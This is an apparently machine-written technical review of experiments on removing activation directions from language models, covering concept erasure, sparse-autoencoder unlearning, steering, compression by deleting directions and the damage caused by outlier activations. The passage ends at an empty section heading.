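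In the restoration test, accuracy recovered fully after mean projection and LEACE, but stayed about 10 points lower after iterative projection of dependency labels. Restoring the labels didn't close that gap, which is good evidence of collateral damage. But the restored accuracies for the other two methods, 96.6% to 96.8%, are above the original 94.1%. Either the labels must provide help that the unedited model didn't have, or the simpler output step used in this test must have improved the predictions. Both effects could hide a little collateral damage from those two methods.

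Accuracy by word class also suggests that removing more directions spreads the harm. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed the 12 coarse parts of speech by mean projection, accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners such as "the" and not at all on verbs or prepositions. Iterative projection, which removes more directions, lowered accuracy by 79 points on determiners, 10 on verbs and 22 on prepositions. For many classes, these percentages seem to be based on only a few dozen words, and all the main results come from single runs.

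### When random directions do more harm

In the BERT results, removing concept directions does far more harm at low rank than removing the same number of random ones. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports the reverse for small transformers. These two-layer models predict which type of bracket comes next in a nested sequence. The experiment trained a probe to predict, from the residual stream, how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure, then removed the probe's directions from a model of width 64.

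The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

| Directions removed | Drop, probe directions | Drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 19.7 ± 16.9 |
| 4 | 0.6 ± 1.7 | 30.1 ± 18.5 |
| 8 | 1.5 ± 2.8 | 48.5 ± 25.8 |
| 16 | 31.6 ± 44.7 | 62.5 ± 26.2 |
| 32 | 45.8 ± 45.8 | 75.1 ± 22.0 |

The paper also lists a removal of 64 directions, but this deletes the whole space whichever directions are chosen, so it can't be used to compare the choices.

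Removing concept directions can be harmless because a probe may find information that the rest of the model doesn't use. To predict a closing bracket, these models attend almost entirely to the matching opening bracket. In harder versions of the task, blocking that attention link lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4. After the model has found the opening bracket, it may make little further use of the distance.

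The same directions do matter at an earlier step. Removing 8 dimensions from the vectors that the model uses to compute its attention, rather than from the residual stream, reduced the share of attention on the matching bracket by 0.78, and removing 32 reduced it by 0.89. That share is normally close to 1. So a harmless removal at one point in the network doesn't show that the model never uses the concept.

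The averages at 16 and 32 directions hide an abrupt change. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a spread of 44.7 points around a mean drop of 31.6 is close to the widest possible for a quantity between 0 and 100, so almost every case must have lost either nearly everything or nearly nothing. This suggests either a threshold or that the removed subspace sometimes happens to include a direction the model can't do without.

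The random results are harder to explain with the geometry. The damage per direction removed falls from about 10 points at rank 2 to a little over 2 at rank 32. If every feature had ample margin, the first directions removed should have done the least damage. The large spread at rank 2 suggests that removing some random planes interferes with something fragile, while removing others does little damage.

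### Suppressing more features to remove knowledge

Researchers who want a model to forget dangerous knowledge often start with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long list. They hope that each direction corresponds to one feature. Suppressing more of the features linked to a topic should remove more of the model's knowledge of that topic, but also do more harm to unrelated capabilities.

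Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, suppressed 10, 20 or 50 biology-related features in Gemma-2-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Suppressing 10 features worked best, because it added less loss on ordinary web text than suppressing 20 or 50. The number of features made no clear difference on multiple-choice questions about history, geography, computing and ageing. The evidence that suppressing more features causes more side effects therefore depends on the measure.

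These edits differ from projection because they add a large vector to the activation. In a test on an older Gemma model, setting a single biology feature to zero, the closest equivalent to projecting it out, had no noticeable effect on the answer to a biology question. To change the answer, Farrell and colleagues had to set the feature to a large negative value whenever it became active. The side effects may therefore come from the size of the added vector as well as from the number of directions.

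*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. It gave each setting a score that combined how much dangerous knowledge the model lost with how much harmless knowledge it kept, and the best number of features was no higher than 50. The two best settings used 5 and 10 features, and lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 57.1% to 55.2% and 53.5% respectively. The extra 1.7-point drop can't be attributed to removing more directions, because the 10-feature setting also pushed the activations harder, and it pushed them along only one direction; the 10 features only determined when to push.

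Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, suggest that suppressing features harms other tasks because a single feature may combine information that different tasks need. This is close to the superposition argument, but their experiment doesn't test it. They suppressed 10, 50 and 100 features at six layers, but averaged the results across the three feature counts and reported only how much of the targeted knowledge the model lost.

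Holding the rank fixed is a better way to test whether the choice of directions matters. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model of width 4,096 that writes by repeatedly filling in masked tokens. At each of three layers, they chose a subspace of rank 64 and trained the model to shrink its activations within that subspace while keeping its general knowledge. They took the subspace from features that were more active on text about hacking than on ordinary text, from randomly chosen features, or from random directions.

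| Suppressed subspace, rank 64 | Hacking questions | General knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Features linked to hacking | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Removing the features linked to hacking lowered the general knowledge score by 4.3 points, compared with 2.4 points for random directions of the same rank. With a weaker penalty and three training runs, the difference disappeared, and the score was about 63.5% after removing any of the three kinds of subspace.

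The absolute losses are weak evidence about the effect of projection, because training must have changed much more than the component inside the subspace. A random subspace of rank 64 holds only 1.6% of the average feature's squared length at this width, but suppressing it lowered the score on the hacking questions by more than 10 points and left the model giving empty answers to 90 of 100 hacking prompts. The comparison between subspaces is more informative, and Seo and Kim offer a plausible explanation for the difference. They selected features by how much more active the features were on hacking text, and a feature can meet that criterion even if the model also relies heavily on its direction for ordinary text.

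## Experiments that vary the layer and the strength

In experiments, the damage from removing directions rises and falls steeply across layers, and the layer where removal does the most damage depends on the method and the model. The share of the average feature that is removed can't explain this variation alone. A model has the same width, d, at every layer, so removing k random directions takes the same share, k/d, at each one.

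### One layer of BERT at a time

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from each layer of BERT in turn, left the later layers unedited, and measured how well the model still predicted words. They tested two methods. LEACE removed 17 directions, or 2.2% of BERT's 768 dimensions. Iterative projection, which they stopped after 20 rounds, removed 360 directions, or 47%.

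LEACE changed accuracy and loss only slightly up to layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11, near the end of the 12-layer network. Iterative projection did the most harm at layer 6.

This fits the earlier prediction that small removals should do more harm late in a model and large ones more harm early. But LEACE's late peak has at least two other explanations. Belrose and colleagues conclude that BERT's reliance on part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. It's also possible that BERT uses part of speech earlier but can recover it after an edit, because LEACE leaves most of the information about the words themselves in place. BERT has many layers left to do that after an edit at layer 3, but hardly any after an edit at layer 11.

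The peak at layer 6 is harder to interpret because removing any 360 directions would probably do a lot of harm. The random control removed only 18 directions, so it can't show how much of the damage at layer 6 came only from the number of directions removed. Even after 20 rounds, a new classifier could still recover some information about part of speech.

Belrose and colleagues also say that applying iterative projection at several layers turns a model's output into gibberish. The earlier formula for repeated removal may explain this. If BERT lost 360 directions at each of its 12 layers, and the directions at different layers were unrelated, only about 0.05% of the squared length of information written at the start would survive. The loss would be smaller if neighbouring layers shared directions, but it could still be very large.

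### Where a probe reads best and where removal hurts most

Jiang varied the layer while removing a single direction from pretrained models fine-tuned to track bracket depth. At each layer, Jiang trained a probe, projected out its direction at that layer only, and compared the damage with that from removing random directions. The table gives relative losses and numbers layers from 0.

| Model | Layer where the probe reads best | Loss there | Layer where removal costs most | Loss there | Loss there, random direction |
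|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6% ± 3.9 | 7 | 30.2% ± 19.0 | 0.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8% ± 4.5 | 9 | 21.2% ± 23.0 | 0.5% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% ± 0.6 | 19 | 46.3% ± 19.9 | 0.3% |

In the two models of width 768, removing one random direction eliminates 0.13% of the average feature at every layer, but in Mamba-130M the loss falls from 46.3% to 0.7% within four layers.

The exact position of the peaks is less certain. Each figure averages only four training runs, and in Pythia-410M the standard deviation at the peak is larger than the mean. Noise could easily explain the difference between 30.2% at layer 7 and 18.6% at layer 11 in Pythia-160M, but the collapse in Mamba-130M is much too large to be noise.

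Removal does little harm where the probe is most accurate, partly because deleting a probe's direction usually doesn't delete the information. Jiang also trained 60 small four-layer models and, in each, trained a new probe after removing the first one's direction. In 58 of them, the new probe came within two percentage points of the original accuracy. The model had stored the same information along other directions too, so the damage depends on whether later layers used the direction Jiang removed.

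The effect of removing a direction can change from one layer to the next. In the four-layer Mamba trained on brackets, a probe could read the nesting depth perfectly at each of the last two layers. Removing the probe's direction lowered performance by 12% to 14% at the third layer but did not lower it at the fourth, which is followed only by the output step.

A second experiment shows that the late activations do matter as a whole. Jiang copied the activation at one position in layer 22 of Mamba-130M into a run on a different input, with a different bracket depth at that position. This restored 98.4% of the difference in the score of the first input's answer, with one more block still to run. The activation at that layer nearly determines the answer, but the model doesn't seem to depend on any one direction to represent it.

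How much of a concept its subspace contains also depends on the layer. Jiang removed all ten directions that a bracket-depth probe uses. The first layer where this did at least three times as much harm as removing ten random directions was layer 1 in Pythia-160M and layer 13 in Mamba-130M. This is roughly what we'd expect, because bracket depth becomes readable within the first few layers of Pythia and builds up gradually in Mamba. Similarly, a parity probe can capture little at layers before the model has computed parity. Removing that probe's single direction did no more harm than removing a random one in 10 of Pythia-160M's 12 layers and 22 of Mamba-130M's 24.

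### Measured harm as steering gets stronger

Wolf and colleagues tested their quadratic prediction for added vectors on Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, in both base and chat versions. They computed steering vectors for harmfulness and racism from 128 pairs of contrasting prompts, scaled them to a common length r, and added them at up to 20 layers. They asked the models multiple-choice questions on international law, medical genetics and high school computer science from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. For each subject, they averaged the probability of the correct answer over 100 questions.

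That probability was highest near r = 0 and fell on both sides, approaching 25%, the level expected from guessing. The chat version of Llama 2 13B showed the same kind of peak on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A negative r pushes the behaviour in the opposite direction, so the losses on both sides suggest that much of the harm comes from moving the activations at all. But the two sides weren't symmetrical, so the direction also mattered.

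Fitting the quadratic formula to the question-answering results gives values of its curvature parameter c between 0.33 and 0.66. Wolf and colleagues also estimated c without using the accuracy results, by measuring how much steering disturbed the scores of the most likely tokens, and got 0.1 to 0.4. The two ranges barely overlap, though Wolf and colleagues treat them as agreeing. Because the predicted loss depends on the square of c, the fitted values imply a steeper decline than the token-score estimates, by a factor of almost three at the top of the ranges and about eleven at the bottom. I think this supports the shape of the curve but not the size of the loss it predicts.

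The parabolic shape is also only weak evidence against thresholds, because any smooth curve that peaks at zero looks like a parabola close to its peak. Averaging over a hundred questions with different margins could hide abrupt failures on individual questions.

The measurements do give an idea of the practical cost. A length of 2.5 was enough to move the models' behaviour from one side of neutral to the other. With c between 0.33 and 0.66, the quadratic formula on its own would take a correct answer from a probability of 50% to between 43% and 30% at that length. (The real fall should be somewhat smaller, because the average levels off at 25%.)

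### Scaling a projection

Few experiments vary the strength of a projection rather than the length of an added vector. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) shows that scaling a projection after the last layer shifts the token scores in proportion to its strength, up to a common rescaling, and that text degenerates into repetition once the shift exceeds the scores' normal spread. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested strengths from 2 to 20 for a single direction in Qwen3-8B and found degraded coherence at 20.

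Tests at strengths of 2 and above don't show whether removal at half strength does a quarter of the damage of full removal. An experiment on individual features comes closer to answering this. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Lindsey (2024) changed the activity of single features found by a sparse autoencoder. Removing a feature hurt the model significantly more than doubling it did, while dampening a feature changed the output almost as much as removing it.

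Dampening a feature is like removing it at a strength between 0 and 1. Doubling it corresponds to a strength of −1, which moves the activation as far as full removal does, but in the opposite direction. If damage were proportional to the squared displacement, doubling the feature would do as much harm as removing it, and halving it would do a quarter as much.

A threshold explains both results. A dampened feature can fall below it and so have the same effect as an absent one, while a doubled feature stays above it and still counts as present. The dampening result is less decisive than the doubling result because it depends on how strongly Lindsey dampened the features. Even under the quadratic rule, cutting a feature to a tenth of its activity would do 81% of the damage of full removal. Both results are also about the feature that Lindsey changed, while collateral damage happens to other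 features, which lose much less of their signal.

### Activation plateaus

If later layers are insensitive to small disturbances, the output should barely change until a disturbance reaches a certain size. The range over which it barely changes is called an activation plateau. Stefan Heimersheim's interim research report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024) tested for plateaus in the smallest GPT-2 model. He fed the model ten-token passages of web text, took the last token's activation after the first of the 12 blocks, and rotated it towards random directions while keeping its length fixed. He then measured the KL divergence of the new output from the original output.

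The divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. As a control, Heimersheim started from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and the divergence began rising immediately. A flat start alone wouldn't be evidence of a plateau, because a smooth loss curve is also fairly flat near zero, but a smooth curve should be about equally flat around real and artificial activations.

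We can convert the 40 degrees into a number of removed directions, using the cosine of √((d − k)/d) that the BERT measurements confirmed. At a width of 768, this gives:

| Random directions removed | Rotation of the activation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2° |
| 10 | 7° |
| 100 | 21° |
| 256 | 35° |
| 317 | 40° |

A projection also shortens the activation, but the rescaling before each block largely undoes that. If the plateau applied to projections, someone could remove about 300 random directions from an early layer of GPT-2 before the output changed much. The true number might be higher, because Heimersheim's random directions followed the covariance of real activations. He found that completely random directions had much less effect, and these are more like the directions in which a random projection moves activations.

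Jiang's random controls show that this doesn't hold in general. In Pythia-160M, which has the same width as GPT-2, removing 256 random directions seriously harmed performance on bracket depth, and so did removing only ten at the worst layer. These edits rotate the activations by about 35 and 7 degrees, well inside GPT-2's plateau.

The task may explain part of the difference, but the edits also differed. Heimersheim changed the activation of one token, so later layers could still get information from the intact activations of the other tokens. A projection usually edits every token, so later layers lose that source. The plateau may therefore depend partly on later layers recovering information from other tokens, and not just on each feature having a margin.

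Heimersheim warns that the results might have trivial explanations, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on activations that never occur in practice. He also found that rotating an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than rotating it towards a random one, but he later became less confident in this comparison because of problems with the random baseline.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* describes stable regions in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which makes it less likely that the plateau is peculiar to GPT-2. Moving from one prompt's activation to another's typically crossed only one boundary between regions, although it switched hundreds or thousands of gates inside the network on or off. Because the output holds steady within a region, many of these changes in the later layers must cancel out or have little effect.

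A model's text can change even when its output distribution is stable. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes removing a single random direction at all 80 layers of a language model. The behaviour under study remained, but the wording changed in 42 of 50 answers in one test and 44 of 50 in another. A tiny shift in probabilities may be enough to cause this, because once one word changes, everything after it can change too.

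### Self-repair

The plateau experiments disturb an activation slightly. Self-repair experiments remove a whole component, such as the output of an attention layer, and test whether other components compensate for its removal.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) edited a language model's activations while it recalled facts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, and measured how each later layer's direct contribution to the answer changed. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18 and averaged the results over many such replacements. They found that another attention layer compensated for the loss. Most edits affected only a few later layers.

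McGrath and colleagues found the same compensation in models trained without dropout, so it doesn't require that training method, which switches off parts of a network at random and forces it to cope with missing parts. They also found that late feed-forward layers tend to lower the score of the most likely token. This could also reduce the effect of a removal, if those layers lower the score by less when it has already dropped.

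Normalisation layers, which rescale the stream before each block and before the output step, contribute to self-repair even though they don't respond to any particular feature. If an edit shortens the activation, they divide by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that's left. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect, although the original expectation was that nearly all self-repair would come from the attention and feed-forward layers.

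Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, and 2 points of that come from a component that holds 19% of the final activation's squared length and is orthogonal to the rest. Removing the component leaves a score of 8 and 90% of the activation's original length. Normalisation then divides by 0.9 instead of 1, which raises the score to about 8.9. This recovers about 0.9 points of the 2 lost, without using any information about the component.

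After a small random projection, normalisation restores about half of the lost signal, but it amplifies interference by the same factor. At the output step, it scales all the scores by the same factor, so it can restore some of the model's confidence but can't move the correct token back to first place. It therefore helps cross-entropy and KL divergence more than accuracy.

Removing a component, unlike projecting out a subspace, leaves every direction in the residual stream available, so another layer can write the missing information along the same directions. Later layers can also do this after a projection at a single layer, which is why *From Behavior to Mechanism* removes its direction at every layer. Later layers then can't restore anything along that direction, though they could still store the information along another one.

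### Margins or repair

The output can stay almost unchanged after a removal either because the weakened signal is still strong enough for later layers to use (a margin) or because the signal is gone but later layers replace it (repair). Removing the same subspace at every layer helps distinguish the two. It prevents later layers from writing the signal back into that subspace, but the removed share stays at k/d, so a margin should still protect the model.

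The random controls that Belrose and colleagues used for part of speech come close to this test, because they removed the same subspace from the input to every block. The loss rose only slightly, if at all, so the model doesn't seem to need later layers to restore the missing directions when the removal is small and random. This doesn't prove that features have thresholds. The 18 directions removed are only 0.4% of the width of LLaMA 7B, and damage that grows smoothly could also be too small to measure.

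Repair by later layers may better explain the effects of removing concepts. Removing part of speech from one early layer of BERT did little harm, whereas removing it from every block's input did serious harm in all seven larger language models. If later layers can recompute part of speech, only the second edit would prevent them from using it. But the two experiments used different kinds of models and measures, so a fair comparison would need both edits on the same model.

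In Mamba-130M, Jiang's edit at layer 19 did more harm than the edit at layer 23, which did almost none, probably because the blocks in between still used the direction removed at layer 19. Repair by later blocks can't explain the difference, since fewer blocks remain after layer 23 to repair the damage. Overlaps between feature directions can't show whether later blocks still use a direction, because the overlaps don't depend on what the model has left to compute.

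## Evidence that directions are not interchangeable

Features vary enormously in importance, and measurements support an even spread only on average. Some models lose more than a thousand directions at every block with little harm, while others collapse when an edit changes four numbers. Under the simple argument's assumption that features are evenly spread and equally important, removing any k directions would do about the same harm.

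### What the measured overlaps show

In real language models, Liu and colleagues measured the 1/d fall in squared overlap only for token directions in the output head. Those measurements are noisy, and they did not fit a line to them. They did fit the models' loss, and the part that depends on width falls as 1/d^0.91, close to the 1/d expected if overlap caused the errors. But the wider models in these families also have far more parameters, so the loss alone can't show that overlap is the cause.

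The finding that rarer features overlap more comes from toy networks, most of which represented 1,000 features in 10 to 100 dimensions. The most frequent features had a mean squared overlap close to the minimum set by the Welch bound. In some networks, the mean squared overlap of the rarer features was near 1 and hardly fell as the width grew, so deleting one of these features would delete most of the others too.

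The 1/d average also doesn't show whether features are spread evenly or sorted into separate groups. In the earlier example of 4,096 dimensions split into 64 perpendicular blocks, two features from the same block have an average squared overlap of about 1/64, and two from different blocks have none. Since 1 pair in 64 shares a block, the average over all pairs is 1/64 × 1/64 = 1/4,096, the same as for random directions. The measurement therefore fits the sum rule for the total loss but doesn't show which features account for that loss.

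### Features that share a subspace

Features that are never active together can overlap with little interference. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* tested this in a toy network with 12 dimensions and 40 features, split into two groups of 20. Each group had one active feature 75% of the time and none otherwise, independently of the other group. After training, features in the same group overlapped, but features in different groups were orthogonal. Each group took up five dimensions.

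Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, varied the correlations between inputs instead. They trained small networks to store seven features in two dimensions, starting from different random weights. When the inputs were independent, the angles between features differed between networks. When some features always occurred in pairs, the two features in each pair ended up at right angles to each other. A stronger pattern of correlations, in which each feature tended to occur with its neighbours in a ring, produced nearly the same arrangement every time.

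The arrangement also affected how often small input changes that fooled one network fooled another. This happened 5% of the time with independent inputs, 33% with paired ones and 98% with the ring. In image classifiers, where nobody had designed the correlations, classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had more similar directions. So the data at least partly determines which features interfere, and the features a concept overlaps with are unlikely to be a random sample of everything else the model represents.

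The evidence from language models is less direct. The paper on decomposing representation space also describes a method that rotates a model's activations and divides them into perpendicular subspaces, each as independent of the others as possible. The paper tests this on GPT-2 Small by replacing the contents of one subspace at a time with those from a different input. It measures how unevenly the effects are distributed across subspaces with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect. Over five tests, the learned subspaces averaged 0.71 and random ones 0.21. This suggests that each kind of information is mostly in one subspace. It doesn't show that natural groups are perpendicular, because the method forces its subspaces to be.

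### A small example with two groups

Six features can be arranged as two triangles in perpendicular planes, with a₁, a₂ and a₃ in one and b₁, b₂ and b₃ in the other. They share four dimensions and cover every direction equally, so removing any one direction should take an average of 1/4 from each feature.

| Removed | Loss to a₁, a₂, a₃ | Loss to b₁, b₂, b₃ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 100%, 25%, 25% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 25% |
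| The whole plane of group A | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 50% |
| A direction 30° from a₁, tilted towards b₁ | 75%, 19%, 19% | 25%, 6%, 6% | 25% |
| A random direction | 25% each, on average | 25% each, on average | 25% |

The average loss depends only on the number of directions removed, as the sum rule requires, but a task that uses only group B is unaffected in the first two cases. Removing a second direction from group A's plane removes the rest of group A and leaves group B intact.

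If real models are organised like this, removing a concept should harm closely related abilities most and distant ones hardly at all. For example, deleting the direction for Monday might impair the model's handling of the other days of the week but not its arithmetic. Removing more directions would harm distant tasks only once some of those directions lay outside the concept's own group.

Estimation error can cause this. In the third row, the estimated direction is 30 degrees off its target, which is enough to remove a quarter of b₁. Estimation error is therefore another reason to expect widespread harm from the late rounds of iterative projection, whose directions fit mostly noise. Harm could also spread without any overlap if a later layer uses group A to compute something that a distant task needs.

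### Deleting a third of the space at little cost

Researchers delete many more directions to compress a language model than to remove a concept. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos et al. (2024) ran sample text through a model and used principal component analysis to find perpendicular axes, ranked by the mean squared activation along each. They rotated the model's weights to match these axes, which leaves the output unchanged, then deleted the axes with the smallest activations. They did this separately for every attention and feed-forward block.

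The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text after 10% or 30% of the model's directions were deleted. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Model | Width | Unedited | 10% deleted | 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 768 | 27.64 | 29.34 | 43.98 |
| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 10.85 | 10.92 | 12.51 |
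| OPT-66B | 9,216 | 9.33 | 9.43 | 9.85 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 5.47 | 5.89 | 8.12 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8,192 | 3.32 | 3.69 | 5.05 |

Ashkboos and colleagues deleted 30% of the directions in OPT-6.7B, about 1,230 at each of 64 blocks, and this added only 0.21 bits of cross-entropy per token. If the deleted directions had been random and unrelated from block to block, even the 10% cut would have left only about 0.1% of the squared length of information written at the start. The deleted directions must therefore have held very little of what the model uses on this kind of text.

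Damage also grew faster than the number of directions deleted. Deleting 3 times as many directions added about 5 times as much cross-entropy in Llama-2-7B and 22 times as much in OPT-6.7B. Thresholds could cause this, but so could the order of deletion, because each additional direction carries more of the activation than the one before it.

Rank and width together still don't predict how much a model's performance drops. Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *IrekoGPT*, repeated the procedure on newer models. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have a width of 4,096, but deleting 10% of the directions raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.93 in the older model and from 6.24 to 8.05 in the newer one. Deleting 30% raised it to 8.52 and 19.41, respectively. At both levels, the increase in bits per token was about three times as large in the newer model. The difference in how the two models split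 text into tokens is too small to explain that gap. Llama 3.1 may spread its information across more of its directions, since its developers trained it on far more text.

Part of the damage comes from how later weights process the remaining activations. Moriello and colleagues adjusted one weight matrix in each attention block so that its output after directions were deleted came closer to the original output. With 35% of the directions deleted from Llama-3.2-1B, this lowered perplexity from 29.91 to 24.78 without restoring any deleted direction. In Qwen3-1.7B, however, the adjustment raised perplexity from 29.83 to 32.03.

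The researchers measured all these perplexities on the same kind of text they used to choose the directions, so the results may understate the collateral damage. Five common multiple-choice benchmarks provide a broader check. With a quarter of the directions deleted and no retraining, OPT-66B kept 99% of its original score, Llama-2-70B kept 96%, and Phi-2, which has under 3 billion parameters, kept 87%.

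### Two dimensions that BERT can't lose

At the other extreme, removing a few directions can ruin a model. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for coordinates where the normalisation weights at the end of each layer were unusually large. BERT-base has two such outlier dimensions out of 768. Setting their weights to zero in every layer zeroes these coordinates in each layer's output, which is equivalent to projecting out two axes throughout the model. This removes 0.26% of the average feature's squared length.

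When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled two outlier dimensions in BERT, its loss on predicting hidden words rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling two random dimensions instead raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, disabling two outlier dimensions raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

The two dimensions mattered for different tasks. After BERT was fine-tuned on a test of sentence similarity, disabling one of them lowered its score by 23.4 points and disabling the other lowered it by 4.4. On a test of grammatical acceptability, the drops were 2.2 and 22.2 points respectively. But when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both dimensions before fine-tuning, BERT lost at most 2.9 points on any task. The model could learn to do the tasks without them, so they mattered because the later weights had been trained to rely on them.

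Some later work can't test whether outliers matter because it defines them by the damage they cause. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) uses a stricter definition, counting a dimension as an outlier only if disabling it does at least five times as much damage on a chosen task. Kovaleva and colleagues selected dimensions by the size of their weights alone, so the damage they found was not built into their definition.

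### Large outliers that don't matter

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight larger models. They chose dimensions whose values were among the most extreme 1% on at least half of all inputs, set those dimensions to zero, and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly. The table shows six of the models. "Size" is the average number of standard deviations by which the outliers exceed the layer's mean magnitude.

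| Model | Width | Dimensions zeroed | Size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable LM 12B | 5,120 | 23 | 9.2 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 | 38 | 8.8 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| Pythia 12B | 5,120 | 36 | 9.8 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 12 | 11.9 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 9B | 3,584 | 6 | 17.2 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT 13B | 5,120 | 4 | 29.1 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

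Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Removing the largest outliers, which were in OPT and Gemma, did almost no harm, so an outlier's size doesn't predict the damage either.

In most of the models, the outliers raise the scores of common words such as "the". In Pythia 12B, the 36 outliers contribute about as much to the scores of the words they favour as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. Without the outliers, the model predicted a wider range of words and was wrong more often. In OPT 13B, the outliers' contributions to the score of the word they favour add up to almost zero, and Macocco and colleagues suggest they may cancel one another out.

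### Massive activations

The most extreme cases involve individual activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B has at most four activations thousands of times larger than the typical one. They lie in two of the model's 4,096 dimensions, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2.

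Sun and colleagues set these activations to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity went from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. By contrast, Ashkboos and colleagues deleted about 410 directions at every block of the same model, and perplexity rose by only 0.42.

Setting the massive activations to their average values, instead of zero, left perplexity at 5.47. The model therefore needs them as constants. Later tokens attend heavily to the tokens carrying them, which adds a fixed term to the attention output. The exact form of these activations may not be ideal, since *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports better task performance after an intervention that made the hidden states of the tokens carrying them less rigid.

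Massive activations aren't essential in every model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models, using the same definition of a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median.

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity with massive activations zeroed |
|---|---|---|
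| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Mistral-7B and OPT-6.7B have the same width, but one collapses without its massive activations and the other doesn't change. Two sizes of Gemma 3 also differ sharply. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to tell in advance which models depend on these activations.

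Concept removal usually applies a projection at every token, so if the removed subspace includes much of one of these axes, the projection will also shrink the massive activation at the starting token. Adding back the average over all tokens wouldn't help, because the value is huge at one or two tokens and ordinary everywhere else.

### Counting removed variance instead of rank

For compression, the harm from removing directions is predicted better by how much of the activation is removed than by how many directions are. This measure explains why deleting 30% of a model's directions can do little harm. Ashkboos and colleagues also found that it fits the difference between model families, since OPT models tolerate deletion better and lose less of their activations to it. It also correctly predicts that the outlier dimensions in BERT and Qwen matter more than random ones.

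The repair must use either variance, which measures spread around the mean, or mean square, which also includes the mean. The choice matters for massive activations. In Llama-2-7B, the largest has a standard deviation of 141 across inputs, compared with about 0.3 to 0.6 for more typical activations. Setting it to its average removes all its variance without harming the model, but setting it to zero also removes the mean, and the model stops working.

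Using the mean square doesn't solve the problem, because OPT 13B works almost as well without its enormous outliers. A direction can also matter a great deal even if its mean square is modest. SliceGPT measures activations after normalisation, which gives every token the same length. In a passage of 2,048 tokens, the one or two tokens with massive activations therefore supply only 1/2,048 to 2/2,048 of the total. An average direction in Llama-2-7B has 1/4,096 of the total, so these tokens add only two to four times that share to the direction that carries the massive activations.

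A direction's mean square can also understate the importance of a rare feature. A feature active at strength 1 on one token in 10,000 has a mean square of 0.0001, while one active at strength 0.1 on half of all tokens has a mean square of 0.005, which is 50 times larger. Deleting the directions with the smallest mean square first would remove the rare feature before the common one, even if some specialised task depended completely on the rare one.

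More direct tests also suggest that variance is not the full explanation. Removing Jiang's variance-matched random directions did far less harm than removing the probe directions, though the matching was loose. In the GPT-2 Small experiment, if variance determined each subspace's effect, dividing the effect by the variance should have made the effects roughly equal. For the learned subspaces, the division barely changed the Gini coefficient in the first test, from 0.89 to 0.90. In the third test, the coefficient fell from 0.63 to 0.38, so variance explained part of the difference.

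### How sensitive the output is

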